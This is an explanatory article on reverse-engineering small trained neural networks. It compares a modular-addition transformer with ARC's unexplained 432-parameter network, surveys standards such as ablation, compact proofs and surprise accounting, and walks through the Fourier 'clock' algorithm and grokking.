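# Fully reverse-engineered small neural networks and what they show about size and understandability

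## The question: few parameters or a simple task?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers that the network multiplies by. Reverse engineering a network means working backwards from those numbers to the algorithm it uses. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained most of how a network with roughly 227,000 adjustable numbers works. That network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 adjustable numbers, which finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC reported in *AlgZoo* in January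 2026 that it had not fully explained this network.

The network that was understood is about 500 times larger than the one that was not, which is probably the reverse of what a newcomer would guess. People may be able to understand a trained network because it is small enough to go through piece by piece, or because its task is so simple that there is not much to find. We need some vocabulary to state either explanation exactly.

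### The parts of a network

A parameter is one adjustable number in a network, and a network's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Most parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The computer applies a weight matrix to a list of inputs one row at a time. For each row, it multiplies each input by the number in the matching column and adds up the results to get one output. A matrix with 512 rows and 128 columns has 65,536 parameters, and two matrices of that size contain more than half of the parameters in the modular-addition network.

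A neuron takes one of these sums and applies a simple function to it. In all the networks in this section, the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Without it, two weight matrices in a row would be equivalent to a single matrix. ReLU lets a network apply different calculations to different inputs. A group of neurons between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and its neurons' values for a particular input are their activations.

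The network's final output is a set of scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's answer. The modular-addition network has 113 possible answers and so 113 logits.

Some inputs are quantities, which a network can multiply directly. Others are symbols, such as words, and for these a network needs an embedding, a table that assigns each symbol its own list of parameters. The modular-addition network treats its inputs as symbols. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own list of 128 parameters, and nothing in the set-up indicates that 5 comes after 4. If the finished network uses the order of the numbers, it learned that order during training.

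The two networks also differ in architecture, the way their matrices fit together. The larger one is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer processes all the positions of its input in parallel. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions by computing a set of weights for each one and passing on a weighted average of the positions' contents. A hidden layer then works on each position separately. The modular-addition network performs these two steps once, with four attention mechanisms in parallel and 512 hidden neurons.

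ARC's recurrent network takes its inputs one at a time. At each step, the hidden layer receives the new input and its own activations from the previous step, using the same matrices every time. The 432-parameter network applies the same 272 parameters to each of its ten inputs in turn, so its parameter count understates the length of the computation. Explaining the tenth step also requires knowing the activations that resulted from the first nine.

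### Ten parameters at work

The smallest version of ARC's task has two inputs, and the second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC gives a recurrent network, built by hand, that solves this version perfectly with two neurons and ten parameters, every one of them either +1 or −1. Call the neurons A and B. Both start at zero, and each time a number x comes in, the network updates them as follows:

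- new A = ReLU(x − A + B)
- new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

After the network receives both numbers, the logit for "the first number is smaller" is A − B, and the logit for "the second number is smaller" is B − A.

If the inputs are 3 and then 1, the first step sets A to ReLU(3) = 3 and B to ReLU(−3) = 0. The second step sets A to ReLU(1 − 3 + 0) = ReLU(−2) = 0 and B to ReLU(−1 + 3 − 0) = 2. The logits are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second position, which holds the smaller number. If the inputs are reversed, A ends at 2 and B at 0, so the network picks the first position.

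The weights show why the answer is always right, so there is no need to test more pairs. After the first step, A holds the first number if it is positive, and B holds its size if it is negative, so A − B equals the first number in either case. The second step subtracts that from the second number. The logit for the first position is therefore the second number minus the first, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller. This argument covers every pair of unequal numbers. The network's algorithm is subtraction, and it is clear what each of the ten parameters contributes to it.

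ARC also trained a network of the same shape, and even with only ten parameters it came out messier than the hand-built one. After a rescaling that leaves its behaviour unchanged, its parameters have the same pattern of plus and minus signs as the hand-built network's, but their values are not tidy, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

### Why nobody writes the algorithm

Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that is large when the logits favour wrong answers and small when they favour right ones. It then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each parameter slightly would lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters a little accordingly. After thousands of repetitions, the loss is usually low. Researchers keep some examples out of training to check whether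 the network has learned a general method or only memorised the answers.

People choose a neural network's architecture, task and training examples, but not the steps it uses to compute its answers. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a network of 24 neurons and 3,216 parameters that learns to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. The weights start out random. As accuracy rises on the examples kept out of training, each neuron's weights settle into waves, rising and falling several times as the input runs from 0 to 66. The researchers did not build these waves into the network and had to work out afterwards what the waves were for.

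Neel Nanda, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), compared this work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The comparison is good up to a point, but a trained network never had source code that somebody wrote, so a short, readable version of it may not exist.

Some networks are constructed rather than trained, with weights set by a person or a program. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes small transformers whose weights are written directly by computer code. A 200-word description of such a model was enough to rebuild it, and the rebuilt models made no errors on unseen examples of their algorithmic tasks. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which also covers constructed networks, warns that this clarity does not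 carry over to trained networks, because a trained network that does the same job may have its neurons in a different order, at different scales, and with their roles entangled.

The order of the neurons is probably the least of these problems. Sixteen neurons can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, but they all give the same network with different labels. ARC also undid the scaling of its ten-parameter network without difficulty. Entanglement is worse, because then no single neuron has a function that researchers can name. Both explanations of why researchers have understood some networks are therefore about trained networks. A constructed network is transparent from the start, whatever its size, so it is not evidence for or against either explanation.

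### Two explanations and four claims

Researchers may have understood certain networks because the networks have few parameters (the size explanation) or because the tasks are simple or highly structured (the task explanation). The two explanations are easy to conflate, and Pearce and colleagues draw on both. They point to size when they liken their models to the fruit flies of neuroscience, small enough for a researcher to map every connection. But to find out why training arrives at a general method, they switch to what they call an even simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s.

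Most of the known successes are small networks that do simple tasks, so either property could equally well explain why they were understood. ARC's list of earlier attempts at full understanding consists of networks that check whether parentheses balance, do modular addition, or carry out related operations from algebra. The informative cases are networks that are small or have a simple task, but not both, and networks that meet both conditions and still aren't understood.

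The word "because" is also ambiguous. It could mean that having few parameters is enough to make a network understandable, or that a network can't be understood unless it has few parameters. The same two readings apply to simple tasks. That makes four claims, and a different kind of case would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Few parameters are enough: researchers can understand any trained network below a certain size. | A tiny network that stays opaque |
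| Few parameters are necessary: researchers cannot understand any trained network above a certain size. | A large network that researchers understand |
| A simple task is enough: researchers can understand any network trained on a simple task. | An opaque network trained on a simple task |
| A simple task is necessary: researchers cannot understand any network trained on a hard task. | An understood network trained on a hard task |

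The claim that a network is understandable if it has few parameters has no definite meaning until "few" is given a number. Nobody doubts that a network with one parameter is understandable, so the claim is true if the limit is low enough. If the modular-addition network was understandable because it was small, the limit has to be at least 227,000 parameters, and every trained network with a few hundred parameters should be understandable too. Someone could keep the claim by lowering the limit to 100, but would then need another explanation for the success with modular addition.

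Each larger network that researchers understand weakens the claim that a network must have few parameters to be understood, because it raises the limit on what counts as few. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This doesn't remove the limit, because someone can know what most of a network's neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how the network reaches its answers.

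A milder form of the size explanation sets no size limit and holds only that more parameters make a network harder to reverse-engineer. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, takes a view of this kind in *Returning to ARC*. He argues that machine learning systems differ from other computations only in being quantitatively more complex, and that even a model with trillions of parameters has an explanation in principle. Comparing the 432-parameter network with the 227,000-parameter one cannot settle whether he is right, because they differ in task and architecture as well as size. A fairer test would hold the task fixed and vary the number of parameters.

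The task explanation needs a definition of "simple" that does not depend on whether anybody has understood the network. Otherwise it is circular, because it uses researchers' success to show that the task was simple and then uses that simplicity to explain their success. Both tasks are simple by everyday standards. Each takes one sentence to state and a line or two to program, and ARC itself describes its tasks as simple. Modular addition also has a good deal of mathematical regularity, which may be what helps.

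A simple task does not determine which algorithm a network will learn, either. According to a research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, networks trained on modular addition learn several different procedures, some considerably more complex than the best-known one. The claim that a simple task is enough has to hold for all of these networks, including those that learned the more complex procedures.

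The two claims of sufficiency will always be harder to refute than the two claims of necessity. One network that researchers understand can refute a claim of necessity, but only an opaque network can refute a claim of sufficiency, and in practice "opaque" means that capable people have tried for a while to understand the network and have not succeeded. They may still succeed later, so how much a failure counts as evidence depends on how many people tried, how long they spent and what tools they had.

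It may also be that neither few parameters nor a simple task is enough to make a network understandable, but that the two together are. A tiny network on a simple task that still could not be explained would be evidence against this claim too, and would suggest that understanding depends on something else, such as how neatly training happened to arrange the weights. Whether the 432-parameter network is such a case depends on what counts as understanding a network, and ARC's test for that differs from the one Nanda and colleagues applied to theirs.

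## What counts as a full account of a network

Researchers use at least four standards for understanding a network. The loosest is to name an algorithm and show that damaging the network has the effects expected if it runs that algorithm. A stricter standard requires an explanation of how every component turns its inputs into its outputs. A compact proof is stricter still, because it must guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less computation than checking every input. ARC's standard, in most respects the strictest, requires an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights, with a penalty for every coincidence that the estimate relies on. Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the modular-addition network mainly by the loosest standard, and ARC judges its 432-parameter network by the strictest, so the contrast between the two networks comes partly from the different tests.

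### An algorithm backed by ablation

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Setting a group of neurons to zero should leave accuracy unchanged if the network ignores them during the task, and reduce it sharply if they are essential. In a more demanding version, the researcher calculates what a layer should output under the proposed algorithm, substitutes those values for the real ones, and checks that the network still gives the same answers. Nanda and colleagues did this with parts of the modular-addition network, one at a time.

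These tests are easy to run and expose many wrong explanations, but many flawed or incomplete ones can still pass. A layer can pass even if nobody knows how it does its job, because the test checks only its inputs and outputs. An explanation can also pass when each step is tested separately but fail when the steps run in sequence, because each step then starts from the slightly wrong results of the one before. Five steps that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could together be wrong on as many as 10%.

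To close the second gap, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed four axioms that an explanation should satisfy on nearly all inputs. One compares the explanation's intermediate results with the network's for each step alone, and another does so for all the steps up to that point. The other two make the same comparisons on the network's final answer, after the researcher has swapped steps of the explanation into the network. They point out that the evidence for the modular-addition account covered single steps but not accumulated ones. They ran the missing tests, and the account passed. The axioms also worked for a transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. Each problem had ten conditions and at most five true-or-false variables. The network first separates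 its input into conditions and then tries the 32 possible combinations of true and false.

The axioms still leave the first gap open because they don't specify what makes a step readable by a person. Palumbo and colleagues regard this as subjective. A step that is just a long list of inputs and outputs could satisfy all four axioms.

### No lookup tables

The modular-addition network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can run its hidden layer on all of them and record the results. The list would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the layer, because it only repeats the layer's behaviour in another form. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original account, by Nanda and colleagues, had a similar gap, because it described what enters and leaves the hidden layer but not how the layer gets from one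 to the other.

Yip and colleagues measure understanding of a layer by how much computation it takes to check a claim about the layer's behaviour on every input. Without an explanation, the check means running the layer on each input in turn. The number of steps is then roughly the number of inputs multiplied by the number of parameters, which they equate with zero understanding. A good explanation could reduce this to roughly the number of inputs plus the number of parameters. For one 512-by-128 matrix and 12,769 inputs, that would be a reduction from about 840 million steps to about 80,000. They nearly reached the lower figure for a close relative of the modular-addition network, using an explanation described in the next section.

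This standard rules out explanations that only look complete. It may also be too strict for a network that has memorised arbitrary facts. If a network stores a hundred random telephone numbers, a table of names and numbers may be all there is to find.

### Proofs shorter than checking every input

A compact proof takes the same idea from one layer to the whole network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. The networks have a single attention mechanism and no hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their size follows from the published dimensions:

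- an embedding of 32 parameters for each of the 64 numbers, which makes 2,048
- another 32 parameters for each of the four positions, which makes 128
- four 32-by-32 matrices in the attention mechanism, which makes 4,096
- a final 32-by-64 matrix that produces the logits, which makes 2,048

The total is 8,320 parameters, about 19 times as many as in ARC's unexplained network.

The algorithm is easy to describe. At the last position, the network gives each of the four numbers a score, and the attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The score rises by about 1.24 on average when the number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of one that is smaller by 1. If the list is 5, 21, 10, 20, then 21 gets about 77% of the weight, 20 gets nearly all the rest, and 5 and 10 get almost none. Each number then raises its own logit in proportion to its weight,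 so 21 gets the highest logit.

Before attempting a proof, Gross and colleagues supported this account with the usual kinds of evidence. Setting the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order of the list hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that can only affect the answer when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. They worked out the algorithm on one network and then confirmed it on all 151 networks they had trained, which differed only in the random numbers used in training.

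Each proof by Gross and colleagues consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a percentage from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of this architecture, this percentage cannot be higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is in effect the number of arithmetic operations in the program. A program that always returns 0% gives a very short but useless proof, while one that runs the network on all 16.8 million lists gives the exact accuracy and a very long proof. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, most of them well between these extremes. The table shows results for a few of them, averaged over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained numbers rounded to powers of two.

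| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic, basic version | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network simplified | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Quadratic in those two parts | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

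The cubic proof is named for its computation, which grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position (here, 64). Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't do more harm than repeating the most harmful one would. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It also assumes the worst about their order. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the guarantee is still above 95%.

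A proof that runs in less than cubic time cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use the rest of the explanation. The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number being scored and hardly at all on the last number in the list. The program can therefore treat the scores as depending on size alone, put an upper limit on the error this introduces, and check pairs of numbers instead of triples. The guaranteed accuracy drops to between 61% and 70%, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

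The last column of the table counts the free numbers that someone would still need to read off from the network after accepting the explanation. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each logit on each possible list. The sub-cubic proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000, which is still not far from the number of parameters in the network. Many of these are in the copying step. Gross and colleagues could not find an efficient way to prove that copying works without multiplying out the matrices, and they take this as a sign that they don't really know how the network copies 64 different numbers through a space of 32 dimensions. The one-sentence algorithm, "attend to the largest and copy it", leaves this unexplained.

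The saving in computation grows quickly with the length of the list. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which is infeasible. The cubic strategy guaranteed 88.4% in under two minutes.

A compact proof guarantees what it proves, so nobody has to trust the researcher's reading of a plot. But the standard has no natural threshold for a full account. The cubic proof gives a strong guarantee from a fairly shallow understanding of the network, while the shorter proofs use more understanding and give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues say the guarantees weaken because a simplified description of the network nearly always loses something. When they compared networks under the same kind of proof, the ones that the simplification fitted better tended to get better guarantees.

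### Why small errors compound

A proof has to allow for the worst case, and the worst cases of different parts often cannot happen together. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that depend on the same input. The terms are 0 and 10 for one input and 10 and 0 for another, so the sum is always 10. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each term separately gets 0 for both, and can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. One trick that Gross and colleagues use reduces this kind of loss by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without it, the basic sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

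Leftover errors in the weights cause a similar problem. The sum of 32 errors that are each +1 or −1 at random is typically around 6 in size, because most of them cancel, but in the worst case it is 32. If the results go through two more sums of the same kind, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each simplification was good, but the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They could confirm that the errors did not build up by multiplying out the matrices, but they had no shorter explanation and suspect that often none exists.

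If they are right, this is a serious obstacle for proofs about large networks, where errors pass through many more layers. It is also a reason to doubt that a weak guarantee always means poor understanding. Someone could understand every pattern in a network and still be unable to prove that the rest is harmless noise.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC funded the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. In 2024 Jacob Hilton set out an alternative in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The researcher assumes, rather than proves, that the unexplained parts of a network have no hidden structure, makes a best guess on that basis, and revises the guess if someone points out structure. Hilton compares this to estimating what fraction of π's decimal digits are zeros. Proving that the fraction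 is a tenth seemed out of reach, but treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

ARC now calls an estimate of a network's accuracy or average output "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's weights, without running sample inputs and averaging. A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. For a network that chooses between ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate by someone who has not yet looked at the weights. For the networks that find the largest number, Gabriel Wu built an estimator, described in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of putting a limit on them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

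ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between deducing an answer and extrapolating one. Suppose that a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator may count those hundred inputs as 1s, but it has no structural basis for extending that result to other inputs, so its estimate of the average stays close to 0. The estimate can move to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and offers the absence of random sampling as a rule of thumb.

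One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling, which is hard to beat. If a network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random inputs will usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, without any knowledge of how the network works. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well. More exactly, the conjecture is that each architecture has an estimation procedure that works for every setting of the parameters, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network with those parameters. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of parameters, and the procedure's squared error must be no greater than that of sampling with about the same amount of computation. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the procedure to do well on average over many randomly chosen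 questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers.

If a method can match sampling in every case, ARC expects it to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to see the disaster once. Someone who knows that there are three independent conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. So far, ARC has beaten sampling for wide networks with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026).

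### Counting the surprise

Matching sampling is a practical goal, and ARC generally considers it easier than full understanding. For full understanding it uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a network's performance is still a coincidence after the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss, and ten bits is the surprise of calling ten in a row. The total has two parts:

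total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part penalises an explanation for each network feature it cites that could have been different. Without this penalty, a researcher could explain anything by listing enough details.

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and reduces the surprise by only slightly more than that,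 but the last observation builds on it. That observation, which takes 7 bits, is that the bottom half of the circuit has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. The bottom half's output is therefore always the opposite of the top half's, so one of them must be TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is the 23 bits needed to state the three observations.

ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Both are measured in bits. If only one candidate in 2^23 would have the right pattern by chance, finding one takes 23 bits of selection, and an explanation with 23 bits of total surprise leaves nothing unaccounted for. ARC uses this method to put its trained ten-parameter network at about 40 bits, which it regards as a plausible match.

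Surprise accounting deals with lookup tables better than a flat ban on them does. A table of a network's outputs is a poor explanation if the network has learned a general rule, because stating the rule takes fewer bits. If the network has only memorised arbitrary facts and no shorter description exists, the table is good enough.

The method's main weakness is that the count depends on the assumptions behind it. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely, and ARC had no principled way of choosing such assumptions when it introduced the method. It is also hard to know how much optimisation went into a trained network. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but the real figure could be much lower. Deciding that a network is "fully understood" therefore involves more judgement than the use of a numerical count implies.

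Unlike the other standards, ARC's does not require a person to understand the network. ARC expects most networks to contain structure too complicated for anyone to follow, and it would accept an explanation in a formal language that is as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates. ARC's standard is also stricter than the others in one respect, since knowing what most of a network's neurons do would not meet it until someone turned that knowledge into a good enough estimate.

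### Many explanations of one network

Naming an algorithm seems to imply that the network runs that algorithm and not another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual criteria can pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. The first example network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and only 18 connections.

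They searched in two ways. First, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining pieces that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of reading each piece's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per piece, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started with two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. A group of neurons qualified only if replacing its activations with those from another input always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

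Other networks gave similar results. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working pieces in its last few layers alone.

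Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that an account should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out, or in testing it against many criteria at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes the second approach, assessing accounts of this kind against a list of explanatory virtues. It finds them strong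 on faithfulness and openness to refutation but weak on general laws that would connect one network with another.

Stricter causal tests may not be enough either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but that assumes networks store information linearly, which the causal test itself does not establish. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal tests as necessary but looks for further theory, partly because a pass-or-fail test is little use for judging partial explanations.

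The problem is probably smaller than the figure of 45,543 suggests. A piece of a network that can compute XOR after the rest is removed need not be the piece that the intact network relies on, and requiring an explanation of every component would rule out any account that omits half the neurons. The result hardly affects proofs and estimates, because they don't compete in the same way. Gross and colleagues have 102 valid proof strategies for the same networks, and none contradicts another. The result counts most against explanations that rest on ablation alone. The case for the modular-addition algorithm is stronger because it also draws on patterns in the weights.

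The experiments also bear on the role of size. With the task held fixed, bigger networks had many more incompatible explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained the network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. This suggests that the ambiguity comes more from spare capacity, beyond what the task needs, than from the number of parameters.

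## A transformer that adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues announced in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm of their modular-addition network. Other papers still describe the result that way, including *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the work to multiplication. Several groups have since re-examined modular addition and found that the original account did not explain one step of the algorithm, and that the network probably carries out that step differently than described. The rest of the account has held up well.

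### The network and its training

The network reads three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign, and produces its logits at the equals sign. Adding up its parts gives the parameter count (an offset is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum):

| Part | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 114 symbols × 128 | 14,592 |
| Markers for position in the input | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
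| Into the hidden layer | 512 × 128, plus 512 offsets | 66,048 |
| Out of the hidden layer | 128 × 512, plus 128 offsets | 65,664 |
| Matrix that produces the logits | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

The four attention mechanisms that run in parallel are called heads. The network's method is easiest to see in the embedding, which holds only about 6% of the parameters.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and used the rest as a test. The network has almost 60 parameters for every training pair, easily enough to memorise the answers, and at first it does. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it gets all of them right but does badly on the unseen pairs. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stays low for thousands more passes, then rises to nearly 100% at around pass 10,000. This late jump from memorising to a general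 method is called grokking.

### Adding angles

Modular addition works like the hour hand of a clock, which moves from 9 to 2 in five hours. One way to add modulo p is to place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle and add the angles of the two numbers. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so a sum of p or more wraps around to its remainder.

The numbers don't have to go around the circle only once. If each step of 1 covers k times the distance, then counting from 0 to p goes around k times. This k is the frequency. With w = 2πk/p, the angle of a number a is wa. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed has four steps:

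1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
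4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A weight matrix can do step 3 by itself, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the matrix can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no weight matrix can multiply two inputs together. Most of the later revisions concern this step.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the number 5 sits at five sevenths of a turn and 4 at four sevenths. The sum is nine sevenths, which is the same position as two sevenths, so the answer is 2. There are three different frequencies for p = 7 (4, 5 and 6 only repeat them in the opposite direction), and they give these scores:

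| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

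Extra frequencies matter more when p is 113. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because its angle is off by 14 × 8/113 = 112/113 of a turn, almost a full turn. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, an answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4, and one wrong by 16 about 2.6.

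### The evidence in the weights

A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. There are 56 frequencies for p = 113, and a table of unrelated numbers would contain some of each. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding, they found significant amounts of only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

The same five frequencies appear at the network's output. Multiplying the two matrices that follow the hidden layer gives a single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. A combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduces this matrix with an error of less than 0.55%. The matrix combines the neurons' activations into quantities close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as step 2 requires, and these functions explain between 93% and 98% of the quantities' variance.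 Across all pairs of inputs, the network produces about 1.4 million logits. The formula from steps 3 and 4, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of their variance.

The other 5% seems to be mostly noise. Replacing the logits with the formula's values reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so the network does better when it follows the proposed algorithm exactly. Deleting all but the five key frequencies from the logits also reduced the loss, by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry those five raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

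Four more networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results, each with its own three or four key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used in training, and concluded that every network that had learned to generalise under their standard training ran some version of this algorithm. But in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, even though the network was almost never wrong.

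The evidence about individual neurons is less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a combination of waves and products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the approximations raised the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 neurons kept their real activations in that test.

### Why the jump is sudden

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to study the long flat stretch before the jump. At each stage of training, they removed these frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the pairs without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them raised the loss more and more, even though the network's ordinary loss barely changed. The network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the circle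 algorithm, but leftovers of the memorised solution still spoiled its answers on unseen pairs. Performance on those pairs did not jump until the leftovers disappeared, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

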